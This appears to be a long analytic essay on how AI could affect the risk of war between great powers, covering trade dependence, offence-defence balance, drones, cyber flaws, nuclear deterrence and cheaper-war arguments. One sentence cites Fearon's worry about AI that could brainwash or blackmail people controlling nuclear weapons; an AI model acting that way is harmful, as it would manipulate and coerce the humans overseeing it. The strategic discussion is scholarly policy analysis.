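Advanced AI needs equipment and materials that come from very few places. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets, motors and many electronic parts. If AI systems ran factories, hospitals and power grids, losing access to these suppliers could damage almost every industry at once.

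The damage might arrive slowly, however, because existing chips keep working when imports stop. If a country's computing capacity would otherwise double every year, a year without new chips would leave it with half the capacity it had expected, and two years with a quarter. Governments often expect short wars, and one that expected to win in six weeks might give this loss little weight, although it would take the loss seriously if it expected a long war.

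Losing energy or access to foreign AI services would hurt sooner. An AI model that runs on a foreign company's computers can become unavailable the same day. That risk would make war more costly for a country that relied on the model, but it would also give its government a strong reason to find a replacement before any crisis.

The United States and China both rely, directly or indirectly, on Taiwan's chip industry, and a war over the island could ruin the factories for everyone, which gives both a reason not to fight. But Lindsay points out that TSMC may also raise the stakes by making Taiwan more important to the United States. The industry favours peace only if it adds more to the expected damage of a war than to the value of controlling or protecting the island. Building chip factories elsewhere would reduce both, so the effect on the risk of war is hard to predict.

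### How automation could weaken dependence

Much of today's trade exists because workers cost less in some countries than in others. If a company can make a product for $10 at home or $5 abroad, and shipping costs $1, importing it saves $4. If robots cut the cost of production to $3 in both places, importing costs $1 more than producing at home, so production moves home.

*agi and war* replies to Jones that killing people today destroys the most valuable part of an economy, because most of the value of production goes to human workers. That reason for restraint would weaken if machines did most of the work. If two states had similar machines, the likelier problem is that neither would need the other's workers, even if both still valued their own citizens' lives.

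Domestic automation lowers the cost of war in the same way as the additional foreign suppliers that Martin and colleagues describe, because a country can fight one trading partner and still get the goods elsewhere. A robot factory at home is even more reliable than a foreign supplier, since a naval blockade cannot stop its deliveries to domestic customers, although it might stop its raw materials.

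Trade would not disappear, because countries would still have different minerals, energy supplies and specialised industries. Its total value could rise as the world became richer. But whether trade deters war depends on how much each country would lose relative to what it has and what it hopes to win. If a country's trade with a rival doubled while its economy grew tenfold, that trade would fall by four-fifths as a share of its income.

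Countries that now depend on manufactured exports would see these changes coming. In Copeland's theory, expecting less trade could make them more dangerous before the trade ended. They seem to have little to gain by fighting, though. They could seize a mine or an oilfield, but they could not make foreign customers buy goods that robots in the customers' own countries produced more cheaply. The danger seems greater for a country that relies on imported chips or minerals and expects its supplier to withhold them.

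### Dependence as a weapon

Dependence gives a supplier a way to hurt its customers. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman developed this idea in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), observing that global networks for money, data and production often run through a few central points. A government with authority over such a point can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or deny others access to it (the "chokepoint effect"). A customer of a network with many equal suppliers would be much harder to coerce.

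The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. CSIS notes that China has tightened its rare-earth export licensing since 2023. In October 2025 China announced much broader controls on rare earths, and President Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff. Within three weeks the two governments agreed to a truce and held back both measures.

That episode can support either side of the argument. Each government could do serious economic damage to the other, and both stepped back, much as the theory of peace through trade predicts. They also used tariffs and licences rather than military force. If economic pressure lets governments show resolve or win concessions without force, it may replace some wars. But each threat gives the target a reason to build its own chip factories or mines, so both sides may have less to lose in the next dispute.

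Europe's reliance on Russian gas shows that a badly balanced trade relationship can provide little protection. Asialink's *Managing Sino-American interdependence* attributes this to the trade being unequal and concentrated in one sector, which made it easy to use as a weapon. Russia went to war with Ukraine, not with its main European customers, so the case doesn't directly test whether trade prevents war between trading partners. But it suggests that Russia either expected those customers to keep buying or was willing to lose them.

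AI models can also make American companies dependent on Chinese developers. Some American businesses have adopted Chinese models with downloadable weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. In October 2025, for example, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen model, which he called fast and cheap.

A company that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep running it after trade stops. China could withhold future versions but could not take back the existing ones, so the models give it little leverage, and losing access to China would do their users little immediate harm. A hidden flaw in a model could be a serious security problem, but it would not give American companies a stake in peace. The growing use of Chinese models is therefore much weaker evidence of interdependence than the number of users might suggest.

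### The effect of separating the American and Chinese economies

Governments that fear economic coercion may try to reduce their dependence before a crisis. In the example, B could cut its potential loss from 6 to 2 by making more goods at home. But A would then return to its gamble, ending the peace and lowering B's average result from 24 to 14.

*The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2025) examines this trade-off with a model of the United States, China and their trading partners. Two leaders negotiate over a dispute, and each privately knows how much they would lose in a war beyond the economic damage. Both are tempted to understate these losses to get better terms. If both understate them too far, talks fail and war follows.

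In the model, the country that would lose more from war makes the larger concession. With actual trade data, China concedes the equivalent of 0.2 per cent of American consumption in the mid-1990s to keep the peace. This concession shrank as the United States came to rely more on Chinese goods, and by 2015 it had effectively disappeared. The same growth in trade made war less likely by raising its total cost.

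American tariffs reverse both effects, improving the country's bargaining position but weakening both governments' reasons for restraint. In this model, a 13 per cent tariff on Chinese goods would maximise American consumption in peacetime. Accounting for the risk of war lowers the best tariff to 8 per cent when relations start out safe. It returns to 13 per cent only if the chance of settling a dispute peacefully falls below 0.6, because a country that expects war has more reason to limit its losses.

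These figures depend on the war being conventional and damaging both sides equally. War interrupts imports from the enemy, but imports from other countries can replace goods that damaged factories no longer make. The model also treats the original dispute as independent of trade, but American and Chinese quarrels over chips and rare earths are partly about trade itself. Selling more chips could raise the cost of war but also strengthen the rival's armed forces.

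### How automation could test the claim

Trade volumes alone would not show whether AI was making powers more dependent on each other. Researchers would need to estimate how much of its income each country would lose in the first month, the first year and the first five years after trade stopped. These estimates should account for substitutes and existing stocks, so a downloaded model would count for little and a mineral that nobody else could supply would count for much more. Researchers should also look for evidence of what governments expected, such as stockpiles, new factories and long-term supply contracts.

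Automation could then provide a natural experiment, as aviation did. Some pairs of countries trade mainly because their wages differ, and others because one has minerals or energy that the other lacks. As robots spread, dependence on trade should fall faster in the first group. If trade has been keeping the peace, militarised disputes should then increase more in the first group than in the second, after allowing for changes in military strength. If dependence fell sharply and disputes did not increase, trade was probably doing less to prevent war than supporters of the claim believe.

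For the more hopeful prediction to hold, the leading AI powers would have to depend more on each other as their economies automated, and their disputes would have to become rarer or less violent. If the two powers were finding substitutes for each other's chips, minerals and services as quickly as they could, the argument would no longer apply to them, however much they still traded.

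## The claim that defence will outpace attack

A country whose robots could make everything it used to buy from a rival would lose little trade by going to war, but it would still have reason to keep the peace if attacks usually failed. When country A's chance of winning the disputed territory was 0.5 when it attacked and 0.7 when it defended, the bargaining range was 40 points wide instead of 20, because starting a war became less attractive to both sides.

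The extra room for a deal can make up for governments misjudging their chances. When A put its chance of winning at 0.8 and B put A's chance at 0.4, no settlement was possible. If both governments also thought that attacking would lower a side's chances by 10 points and defending would raise them by 10, A would settle for 60 and B would concede 60, so a deal would just be possible. Some writers hope that AI will give defenders this kind of advantage, for example through drones that stop armies or software that attackers cannot break into.

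### Why the balance matters to peaceful states

The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained how the balance between attack and defence can decide whether states that want only to keep what they have still end up fighting. He argued that the seriousness of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence is easier and on whether other states can tell the two apart.

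Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to protect one's own. Jervis separates two questions. One is how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces for attack. The other is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to wait.

The relative cost of defence and attack mainly affects arms races. Suppose 50 cents of defence offsets a dollar of attack, and each side treats all of the other's new weapons as a threat. If A adds $100 million to its forces, B restores its security with $50 million and A answers with $25 million. The race dies out after the two have spent about $200 million in total. If offsetting a dollar of attack instead costs $1.50, B answers with $150 million and A with $225 million, and each round is larger than the last.

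The advantage of striking first matters most in a crisis. When attackers have the upper hand, a government that fears war has reason to start it before its rival does. It also expects wars to be short, so it arms heavily in peacetime, forms alliances in advance and treats ambiguous moves as hostile. When defenders have the upper hand, a frightened government can strengthen its defences, and its neighbours can do the same without threatening anyone.

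Jervis's other condition is whether weapons for defence can be told apart from weapons for attack. A fort, for example, cannot be used to invade a neighbour, but tanks can. If the two kinds of weapon look different, peaceful states can recognise each other, get some warning when a neighbour prepares for war, and agree to ban the weapons that threaten them most. The table shows how the two conditions combine.

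| | Others can tell defence from attack | Others cannot tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Defence is easier | States can protect themselves without alarming anyone | Arming causes some alarm, but rivals can restore their security cheaply |
| Attack is easier | Peaceful states can show their aims, but aggression can still succeed | Even a peaceful state may think it has to strike first |

### Buterin's proposal

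The best-known attempt to apply this idea to AI comes from Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain Ethereum. He wants people to develop protective technology faster than technology for attack, without handing more power to central authorities. He set out this proposal in an essay, "My techno-optimism", which responded to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). He restated it a year later in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration.

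Buterin thinks these two aims support each other. In his view, free and decentralised societies do best when defence is easy. When defence is hard, he expects a war of all against all, and eventually rule by whoever is strongest.

Decentralised protection fits Jervis's second condition well. Jervis noted that citizen militias may lack both the ability and the will to fight abroad, and a vaccine or a secure phone is even less useful for invading a neighbour. But Buterin's recommendation about what people should build makes war between powers less likely only if governments follow it too. A government that thinks attack will win the next war has good reason to fund offensive weapons. Advances in general-purpose AI are also hard to steer towards defence, because a model that helps engineers design a better interceptor can help them design a better missile.

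### Three objections to the theory

The balance between attack and defence is very hard to measure. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, early analysts concluded that defence had regained the advantage, because missiles costing $20,000 had destroyed tanks worth half a million dollars. Later studies cast doubt on this, and five years after the war Jervis still thought a firm judgement impossible. The same weapon can also be used for attack or defence. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman who took part in the interwar disarmament talks, said that whether a weapon was offensive depended on "which end of it you are looking at". German tanks led the invasion of France in 1940, but a well-placed French reserve of tanks might have cut the invaders off.

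Leaders also misjudge the balance between attack and defence, and they act on what they believe. Before 1914 most European governments expected quick victories for the attacker, but trenches and machine guns produced a stalemate. A collection of essays on the theory from Harvard's Belfer Center includes several on this mistake, which Stephen Van Evera called the “cult of the offensive”. In 1939 Britain and France made the opposite mistake, expecting defence to dominate again and thinking no sane German leader would try to conquer the continent.

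In the territory example, there was no settlement that both sides could trust because whoever struck first had a real advantage. A false belief in such an advantage would do the same harm. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) compares the mood before 1914 with the belief, now common in debates about AI, that AI favours whoever strikes first in every kind of conventional war.

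Finally, strong defences can free a state to attack. In 1936 the German foreign minister said that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would realise that France could not come to their aid. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover its troops. Strong defences can also help an aggressor hold land it has already taken, as Germany's did when Britain and France tried to push its army out of France in the First World War.

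This objection is weakest when every state has good defences, because Germany's forts would have mattered less if its eastern neighbours had been equally hard to invade. Its strength therefore depends largely on whether AI-driven defences spread quickly or reach a few powers first.

### Drones and war on land

In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon guesses that AI would favour defence on land once more than one state had it. Attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors and more accurate weapons can find and hit them. Drones have helped Ukraine slow Russian advances in this way. But Azerbaijan adopted drones early and used them to help conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, so at first the advantage may go to whichever side learns to use a new weapon sooner.

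The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues instead that technology such as commercial drones has made attack cheaper and defence more expensive. Its example is a soldier in a trench who steers a commercial drone with a $500 payload into a $5 million tank. But a soldier in a trench is usually defending. Jervis pointed out that Germany could not have broken the French lines in 1940 without tanks, whereas France would not have needed tanks if Germany had had none. Weapons that make tanks easy to destroy should therefore hurt the attacker more.

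CNAS's conclusion fits long-range attacks better. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an Iranian Shahed-136 drone costs $20,000 to $50,000 to produce and a ballistic missile $1 million to $2 million, far less than the American Patriot and THAAD defences against them. An earlier CNAS analysis (2024) described how Russia used such drones to use up Ukraine's interceptors and locate its air defences. A defender that fires a $1 million interceptor at a $35,000 drone spends about $29 for every dollar the attacker spends. A $5,000 interceptor drone would reduce that to 14 cents, so the advantage could shift to the defender within a few years.

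Drones could thus make it harder to take land and easier to bombard it. If two neighbours can easily bombard each other, war does more damage to both, so there are more settlements that both would prefer to fighting. If only one can, it may demand more, or attack because it expects little damage in return.

In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and six colleagues at RAND (2026) examine quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and attack against defence in cyberspace, rather than attack and defence in general. They advise the American armed forces to use AI for mass, deception and cyber resilience, and to keep mission command, in which senior officers set goals and local units decide how to reach them.

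The argument for mass uses the Lanchester square law, a formula from the First World War for battles of attrition. It calculates a force's strength by multiplying the quality of its units by the square of their number. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* illustrates the report's argument with 300 fighter jets, each nine times as lethal as an enemy drone, against 950 drones. The jets have a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones 950² = 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left. RAND estimates that a robotic fighter could cost 4.7 times less than China's J-20 jet, which would make 950 of them cheaper than 300 J-20s.

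Large numbers of cheap drones could help a defender. In *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) think such drones could let the United States deter or defeat a major power that has larger forces. But concentrating drones can also help an attacker, because under the square law a force's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers. Suppose A attacks B, each has 1,000 drones, and B's are eight times as effective because they fight from prepared positions. If B spreads its drones evenly over ten sectors, each sector has a strength of 8 × 100² = 80,000. A can send 300 drones to one sector, with a strength of 300² = 90,000, and break through. If B saw the attack coming, it could stop those 300 by moving seven more drones there.

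Whether mass helps the attacker could therefore depend on whether it is easier to hide forces or to find them. The RAND team expects AI to produce “fog of war machines”, a term used in War on the Rocks in 2019 for automated systems that plan deception. These systems would coordinate decoys, send fake radio traffic and move troops when no satellite was overhead. Combining data from many sensors into one picture belongs to a class of problems that computers cannot always solve quickly, so even a well-equipped force could fail to find its enemy.

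Such deception could hide an attacker's 300 drones as well as a defender's guns. Jervis thought weapons and strategies that depend on surprise were almost always offensive. If reconnaissance satellites have discouraged attacks by making surprise harder, automated deception could undo some of that benefit.

Analysts could test the claim on land by recording how often attackers took and held ground against defenders with similar drones, and how much each side spent to offset the other's purchases. They should count surprise attacks separately. If the claim is right, successful offensives should become rarer as both sides adopt AI, and so should attempts to seize territory. If offensives kept failing but governments kept launching them, defence would have gained the advantage but leaders would not have recognised it, as in 1914.

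### Finding and fixing flaws in software

In cyberspace, attackers start with an advantage because they need to find only one flaw in the millions of lines of code that defenders have to protect. Suppose a system has 100 serious flaws, and an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of finding each one before the defender fixes it. The attacker then has a more than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. With 10 flaws, the chance falls to 40 per cent, and with a single flaw to 5 per cent. Defenders therefore gain little protection until they have fixed nearly all the flaws.

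The RAND team thinks AI could help defenders most by writing new code with fewer flaws. Automated patching would help with older code, but attackers can use the same tools to search for flaws. If AI cut the number of flaws to 10 but doubled the attacker's chance of finding each, the attacker would still succeed 65 per cent of the time. Power stations and weapons can run for years on software that their operators cannot easily update. An AI system that monitors a network has access to all of it, so an attacker who took over that system could control everything it protected.

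Better attack tools could also make cyber operations more important in war. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that most cyber operations have had only tactical effects, mainly because expert operators are scarce. AI agents would relieve that shortage. A government could then attack many parts of a rival's economy or military at once, and might be tempted to do so at the start of a war, before the rival found and fixed its vulnerabilities.

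AI systems might also find weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption, as well as in the code of individual programs. If the discoverers warned people first, defenders could switch to a different algorithm. Newer American standards that aim to withstand quantum computers already exist.

Even so, a weakness in a widely used algorithm affects many products at once, and replacing the algorithm takes far longer than installing an ordinary patch. A state that has stored a rival's encrypted messages might read them later, even if the rival replaces the algorithm now. A government laboratory that found such a weakness might also keep it secret.

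Jervis's second condition is especially hard to meet here. A state can use the same search for flaws to repair a network or to break into one, and a rival cannot see which it intends. A state that had secured its own systems might also feel freer to attack others.

Fearon sees one way insecure networks could mildly favour peace, provided both sides are similarly vulnerable. Commanders who suspect that an enemy has broken into their systems will have less confidence in any complicated operation, so starting a war will look riskier. But a state that could remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling its enemy's would have a great advantage in a conventional war, at least for a while.

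If AI favours defence, defenders should fix a larger share of serious flaws before anyone exploits them, and attacks during international crises should do less damage. The share fixed in power grids and military networks matters most. A fall in the number of known flaws would not be enough evidence, since attackers might be keeping more of their discoveries secret.

### Whether AI could end nuclear vulnerability

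No country can reliably protect its cities from a large nuclear attack. Jervis argued that this vulnerability has much the same effect as a strong advantage for defence, because a state that can retaliate after a nuclear strike can punish any attacker, no matter how badly its own army is losing. Fearon adds that the same ability protects a small country from a much richer one. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

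To change this, AI would have to let a state destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons before launch or stop nearly all of them after launch. Fearon thinks neither is likely. An attacker would need to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same time. Thousands of sensors, weapons and people would have to work together in an operation that nobody could rehearse in full.

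An attack must be extremely reliable to destroy all of a rival's launchers. If the rival has 100 launchers and the attack has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only 37 per cent. To have a 99 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attack would need a 99.99 per cent chance of destroying each one. These figures assume that failures are independent, but in practice a single mistake about decoys could leave many launchers intact.

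A cyberattack on the rival's command system would face other obstacles. Governments can keep their most important systems off outside networks (an air gap) and send orders with random codes printed on paper. An attack would also disable communications only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. Fearon makes one exception, for AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons, because he does not know what a government could do about it.

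Other researchers worry more about AI-aided tracking. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) sets out both sides of the debate. Drones could watch mobile launchers continuously while algorithms combined the drones' images with other intelligence. At sea, sensors between Greenland, Iceland and Britain could detect passing submarines. If governments doubted that enough of their weapons would survive an attack, they might feel pressure to use them first.

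Horowitz also explains why tracking might not work well enough. A mobile launcher can move after a drone spots it and before a missile arrives. Small underwater vehicles have limited power and cannot easily send messages through water, so monitoring the oceans would require better batteries and electronics as well as better AI. He accepts that the risk would grow if AI and these technologies improved faster than most experts expect.

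The 2026 war with Iran offers some evidence. American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks with the help of AI, according to AI Frontiers, yet Iranian crews kept trying to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones found them. If a few nuclear launchers survived such a search, they could still destroy several cities. The war provides less evidence about submarines, and none about what a future AI system might do against a country it had monitored for years.

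### Why defending cities could make nuclear war more likely

A missile shield would save lives if a war broke out, but it could also give its owner a reason to strike first. Suppose A and B each have 100 single-warhead nuclear missiles, and a surprise attack by A would destroy 90 of B's. A then builds a shield that stops 90 per cent of incoming warheads. The table gives the average number of warheads that would reach A's cities.

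| | Without a shield | With a shield |
|---|---|---|
| B launches all its missiles first | 100 | 10 |
| A strikes first and B retaliates | 10 | 1 |

Without the shield, A faces catastrophe whether or not it strikes first. With it, A has a 35 per cent chance of escaping without a hit if it strikes first. If A became convinced that war was coming anyway, it might do so. B can make the same calculation, so it has reason to launch before A destroys its missiles, even if A built the shield only to protect its people.

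This is why Jervis counts the defence of cities as offensive among nuclear powers. He says the same fear was one reason for the treaty limiting American and Soviet missile defences. Some supporters of arms control opposed shields over cities but accepted them over missile silos, because protecting silos strengthens one side's second strike without weakening the other's. Perfect shields on both sides would remove the temptation shown in the table, but also the fear of nuclear retaliation that now discourages conventional war.

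Fearon considers a nearly perfect shield even less likely than a successful first strike, because attackers can fire more missiles, add decoys or use weapons that change course unpredictably. They can also attack without missiles. He argues that if smugglers can bring large quantities of drugs into a country, a state could smuggle in small nuclear devices. Russia has worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could travel long distances and perhaps wait on the seabed.

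These countermeasures support Fearon's view that nuclear vulnerability would survive. But several would make accidents or hasty decisions more likely, so a shield could make a crisis more dangerous even if it failed to protect anyone. A weapon already hidden near a city would leave almost no time for warning, and AI Frontiers estimates that manoeuvring hypersonic missiles cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than 10.

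### Beliefs about a second strike

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that a government could attack because it fears a reliable first strike by its rival, even if such a strike is technically impossible.

Horowitz adds that trust in a technology often changes faster than the technology does. At first people expect too much of it and overlook its errors. After failures they may trust it too little, and their expectations come to match its performance only with experience. He considers the early period the most dangerous for nuclear stability, because a government that overestimates how well its tracking works might take chances in a crisis.

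Horowitz considers governments' confidence in their own second strike the most important factor. A government that trusts its submarines to survive can leave decisions to people and wait for better information, while one that fears losing its weapons may prepare to launch on the first warning, let local commanders decide, or automate part of the process. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted to do this than the United States. AI-aided defence could therefore reduce the risk of nuclear war by protecting a country's own launchers and communications, but increase it by threatening those of a rival.

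Nobody can safely test whether a disarming strike would work, and governments keep the results of submarine tracking secret, but changes in their nuclear forces would provide indirect evidence. If AI is strengthening their ability to retaliate after a first strike, nuclear powers should become more willing to keep forces off high alert and less interested in hidden or automatic weapons. If they respond to AI-aided tracking and missile defence with larger arsenals, faster launch procedures and new ways to evade defences, they no longer trust their existing weapons to survive an attack and reach their targets.

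## The opposing views: AI makes war more likely, or does not change its causes

Some writers expect AI to make war more likely. It could make governments more willing to fight if it left them unsure that their nuclear forces would survive an attack. If robots did the fighting, a government could also start a war without risking many of its own people, and both sides would have less to gain from avoiding war. Other writers doubt that AI will change the likelihood of war much in either direction, because governments go to war for political reasons that better machines would not remove.

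### The cheaper-war argument

For most of history, a state that wanted to hurt an enemy had to put some of its own people in danger. In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke (2019) argues that this danger gave both sides a reason to compromise, and that remotely operated machines are starting to remove the danger. He therefore expects governments to use force more often, but with less decisive results.

If robots cut each side's cost of fighting over the territory from 10 to 2, the bargaining range shrinks from 50–70 to 58–62. Two governments that agree about the odds can still settle, but a small disagreement is enough to prevent it. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.65 and B puts A's chance at 0.55, they can make a deal at the original cost. With robots, A would want at least 63 and B would concede no more than 57.

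Gartzke also thinks leaders would need less political support to use force if few of their own citizens were likely to die. Members of the US Congress with draft-age sons have been reluctant to vote for conscription, which fits this view, since an army of machines would remove that personal stake.

Robots also make it harder for a government to show that it cares about a dispute. Suppose an opponent backs down whenever it sees a military deployment, and its backing down is worth 40 to a determined government and 5 to a reluctant one. A government loses 10 by sending soldiers, so only a determined one would send them. It loses only 2 by sending robots, so either kind would send them, and the opponent learns nothing about which kind it faces. The opponent may then stand firm against a government that is willing to fight.

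Destroying an enemy's robots may not end the dispute either, because the loser can build more and refuse to concede. Gartzke points out that bombing alone did not make Saddam Hussein leave Kuwait in 1991. A side that wants to force a decision, or that cannot win on the battlefield, therefore has reason to attack something its enemy values more, such as factories and eventually people. In Somalia, for example, the deaths of 18 Americans persuaded President Clinton to withdraw.

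This part of Gartzke's argument weakens the claim that war would bring few losses. If robots reduce each side's battlefield losses by 8 but attacks on its cities add losses of 8, its total losses are back to 10 and the range again runs from 50 to 70. Governments that foresaw those attacks would be as cautious as before. Cheap robots are most dangerous when leaders notice the lower battlefield losses but overlook retaliation, or when the enemy cannot retaliate. Powers usually can, so the claim applies less well to war between them than to attacks on weak opponents.

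Gartzke himself is unsure that the total amount of conflict would rise. If one side's machines would obviously win, the other might give way without a fight. But governments might also start using force in places they had previously thought not worth the casualties. He expects small uses of force between rivals to become almost continuous, with a risk of escalation. He also allows that robot forces might become too valuable to risk, like the British and German battle fleets that stayed mostly in port during the First World War.

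### Evidence from drones

Research on drone strikes supports Gartzke's prediction about civilians better than his prediction about the frequency of war. Lindsay cites a study by Gartzke and James Igoe Walsh of militants in Pakistan, who tended to carry out more terrorist attacks on civilians when drones attacked them. This does not show that drones made the United States more willing to fight, and the finding may not apply to powerful states, which have more options than militants.

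The war in Ukraine is closer to a war between powers, and drones have not kept its losses low. Both sides use them in a long war of attrition, which Lindsay thinks they have made worse. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) warns against using unmanned weapons to justify large cuts in the number of soldiers. A government that made such cuts might plan unrealistically in peacetime and then be shocked by the real toll of a war.

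Autonomous weapons can also kill civilians by mistake. On 6 July 2026, Russian drones flew towards the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia without operator control, guided by algorithms trained to recognise fuel canisters. One went off course and killed three people running for shelter. In *Faster, not wiser*, Moffett (2026) calls this the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians. Since the deaths were a mistake, they do not confirm Gartzke's prediction that automation will encourage deliberate attacks on civilians.

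There is little evidence so far that robots make the public more supportive of war. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation from the RAND School of Public Policy, models a confrontation between major powers over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons can encourage aggression by making it more likely to succeed, lowering its economic cost or increasing the political benefits of fighting. But in the dissertation's study of Russian public support for a hypothetical intervention, robots made no significant difference, and moral arguments had the most influence. People might react differently to a real war in which their relatives were dying, so this is only weak evidence against Gartzke's view.

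Unmanned aircraft can help a government avoid escalation. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The United States would have found the death of a crew harder to overlook, though it might not have flown a crew so close to Iran.

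Researchers could test the argument that robotic forces make war more likely by making it cheaper. They could compare each government's disputes before and after it acquired large robotic forces, and would need to include disputes in which the weaker side gave way without fighting. If automation only moved conflict from one place to another, the total number of clashes would stay about the same.

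### O'Hanlon's warning about easy victories

A government can wrongly expect a war to be easy. Michael O'Hanlon, in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war*, warns that aggressors often expect a quick and fairly easy victory, frequently because of new technology. Before 1914, German planners expected railways and a powerful arms industry to help them defeat France in time to turn on Russia. In 1941, after conquering France, Hitler sent his army deep into the Soviet Union without winter coats. American leaders expected helicopters and bombing to succeed in Vietnam, and the Bush administration hoped that precision weapons would make the 2003 invasion of Iraq easy.

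O'Hanlon thinks AI may be especially likely to encourage this mistake. It can speed up the fighting and attacks on command systems, so a government might believe it could eliminate an enemy's leaders at the start of a war.

In the territory example, A's true chance of winning is 0.6 and war costs each side 10. If A wrongly believed that its chance was 0.8, it would insist on 70, the most B would concede. If A got the odds right but expected the war to cost it only 3, it would accept 57. Neither mistake alone rules out a deal, but a theory of quick victory usually includes both. A would then insist on 77, which is more than B would concede, so B would fight.

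Rival governments are likely to disagree in this way about how AI affects the balance of power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong.

O'Hanlon's examples all come from wars, so they can't show how often governments have believed in an easy victory and stayed at peace. He also accepts that quick victories sometimes happen. A study of war plans, including plans that governments never used, would better test how dangerous the belief in an easy victory is.

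Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, judges that AI-aided air power failed in the war on Iran. Such a failure might make leaders more cautious, although the American experience in Vietnam did not prevent optimism about the war in Iraq.

### Lindsay's case that the effect depends on politics

Jon Lindsay thinks nobody can work out AI's effect on war just from what AI does for an army, because AI simultaneously changes each side's power, the cost of war, what governments demand and how uncertain they are.

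If AI makes A stronger and B knows it, B should concede more. War becomes less likely, though A gets its way by threats more often. But many plans for military AI depend on speed, stealth and surprise, so A may have to keep its new strength secret, just as B kept secret its means of disabling A's communications.

The effect on costs is just as uncertain, because the same machines that protect A's troops can do more damage to B. If A's cost of war falls from 10 to 2 while B's rises from 10 to 18, the bargaining range moves from 50–70 to 58–78. The range is as wide as before, but A can expect better terms. AI also gives governments more to quarrel over, such as access to chips, data and skilled people.

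The outcome therefore depends on how governments choose to use the technology. Suppose AI raises A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.8 and cuts each side's cost of war from 10 to 5. The table shows three choices A could make.

| A's choice | Least A will accept | Most B will concede | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal its new strength | 75 | 85 | A gains territory without a war |
| Hide its strength for use in battle | 75 | 65 | No deal is possible |
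| Hide its strength, but treat peace itself as worth 15 | 60 | 65 | The two sides can settle on roughly the old terms |

Lindsay argues that a government cannot have the most power, the lowest costs, the most influence and the greatest stability all at once. It will probably have to choose between more influence and a lower risk of war. He thinks AI cannot make that choice, even if it helps leaders compare the options.

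An uncertain effect could still be large, however. Armies have good reason to keep their methods secret, so the choice in the table that leads to war may be more common than the others. If so, military AI would usually make war more likely, even though nothing in the technology requires it. Lindsay's argument is a good reason to study how governments behave, but it does not show that the danger is small.

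Lindsay also doubts that AI will perform as well in war as in business. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), he argues that AI companies operate under the rule of law, while war is anarchic, rare and unpredictable. He expects military AI to make coordination harder and human judgement more important. That seems right for systems that mainly make predictions for people to use. AI that matched people at most military work could do much of the coordinating itself, although it would still have little experience of war between great powers.

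### Weisiger's case that the effect would be small

The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects AGI to bring real military advantages but few easy victories. AGI could make better and faster decisions than people, but he sees limits to how much either improvement would help.

Good decisions are worth less against a deliberately unpredictable enemy, like Fearon's general who tosses a coin. If a defender can block only one of two mountain passes and chooses at random, even a perfectly intelligent attacker will find the defender waiting half the time. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 relied on deceiving the French and British about where the main attack would come, and it could have failed if they had understood sooner. AGI might have found Germany the best gamble available, but the outcome would still have been uncertain.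 Weisiger adds that a new system might have blind spots that an enemy could find and exploit.

Speed encourages enemies to adapt. In Ukraine, both armies have used radio jamming and simple nets against drones. Any weapon that gives one side a large advantage becomes an obvious target for the other, so an army would have to keep replacing its best equipment. An army that starts with 10,000 drones, loses 1,000 a day and receives 300 will run out in about two weeks. After that, it can lose only the 300 a day that its factories supply.

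This limit may not last if AI also runs the factories. A country that could build drones as fast as it lost them might keep up an attack that would exhaust an army today. Its enemy could automate production as well, but the country with more factories and raw materials would have an advantage that clever tactics might not overcome.

Military victory would still not guarantee political control. The United States defeated the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted. Weisiger thinks AI propaganda could make control harder, because people who suspected a message came from the occupier's AI might resist more fiercely. A government that only wanted to destroy a rival's weapons would not need political control. Gartzke also expects machines to make occupation cheaper.

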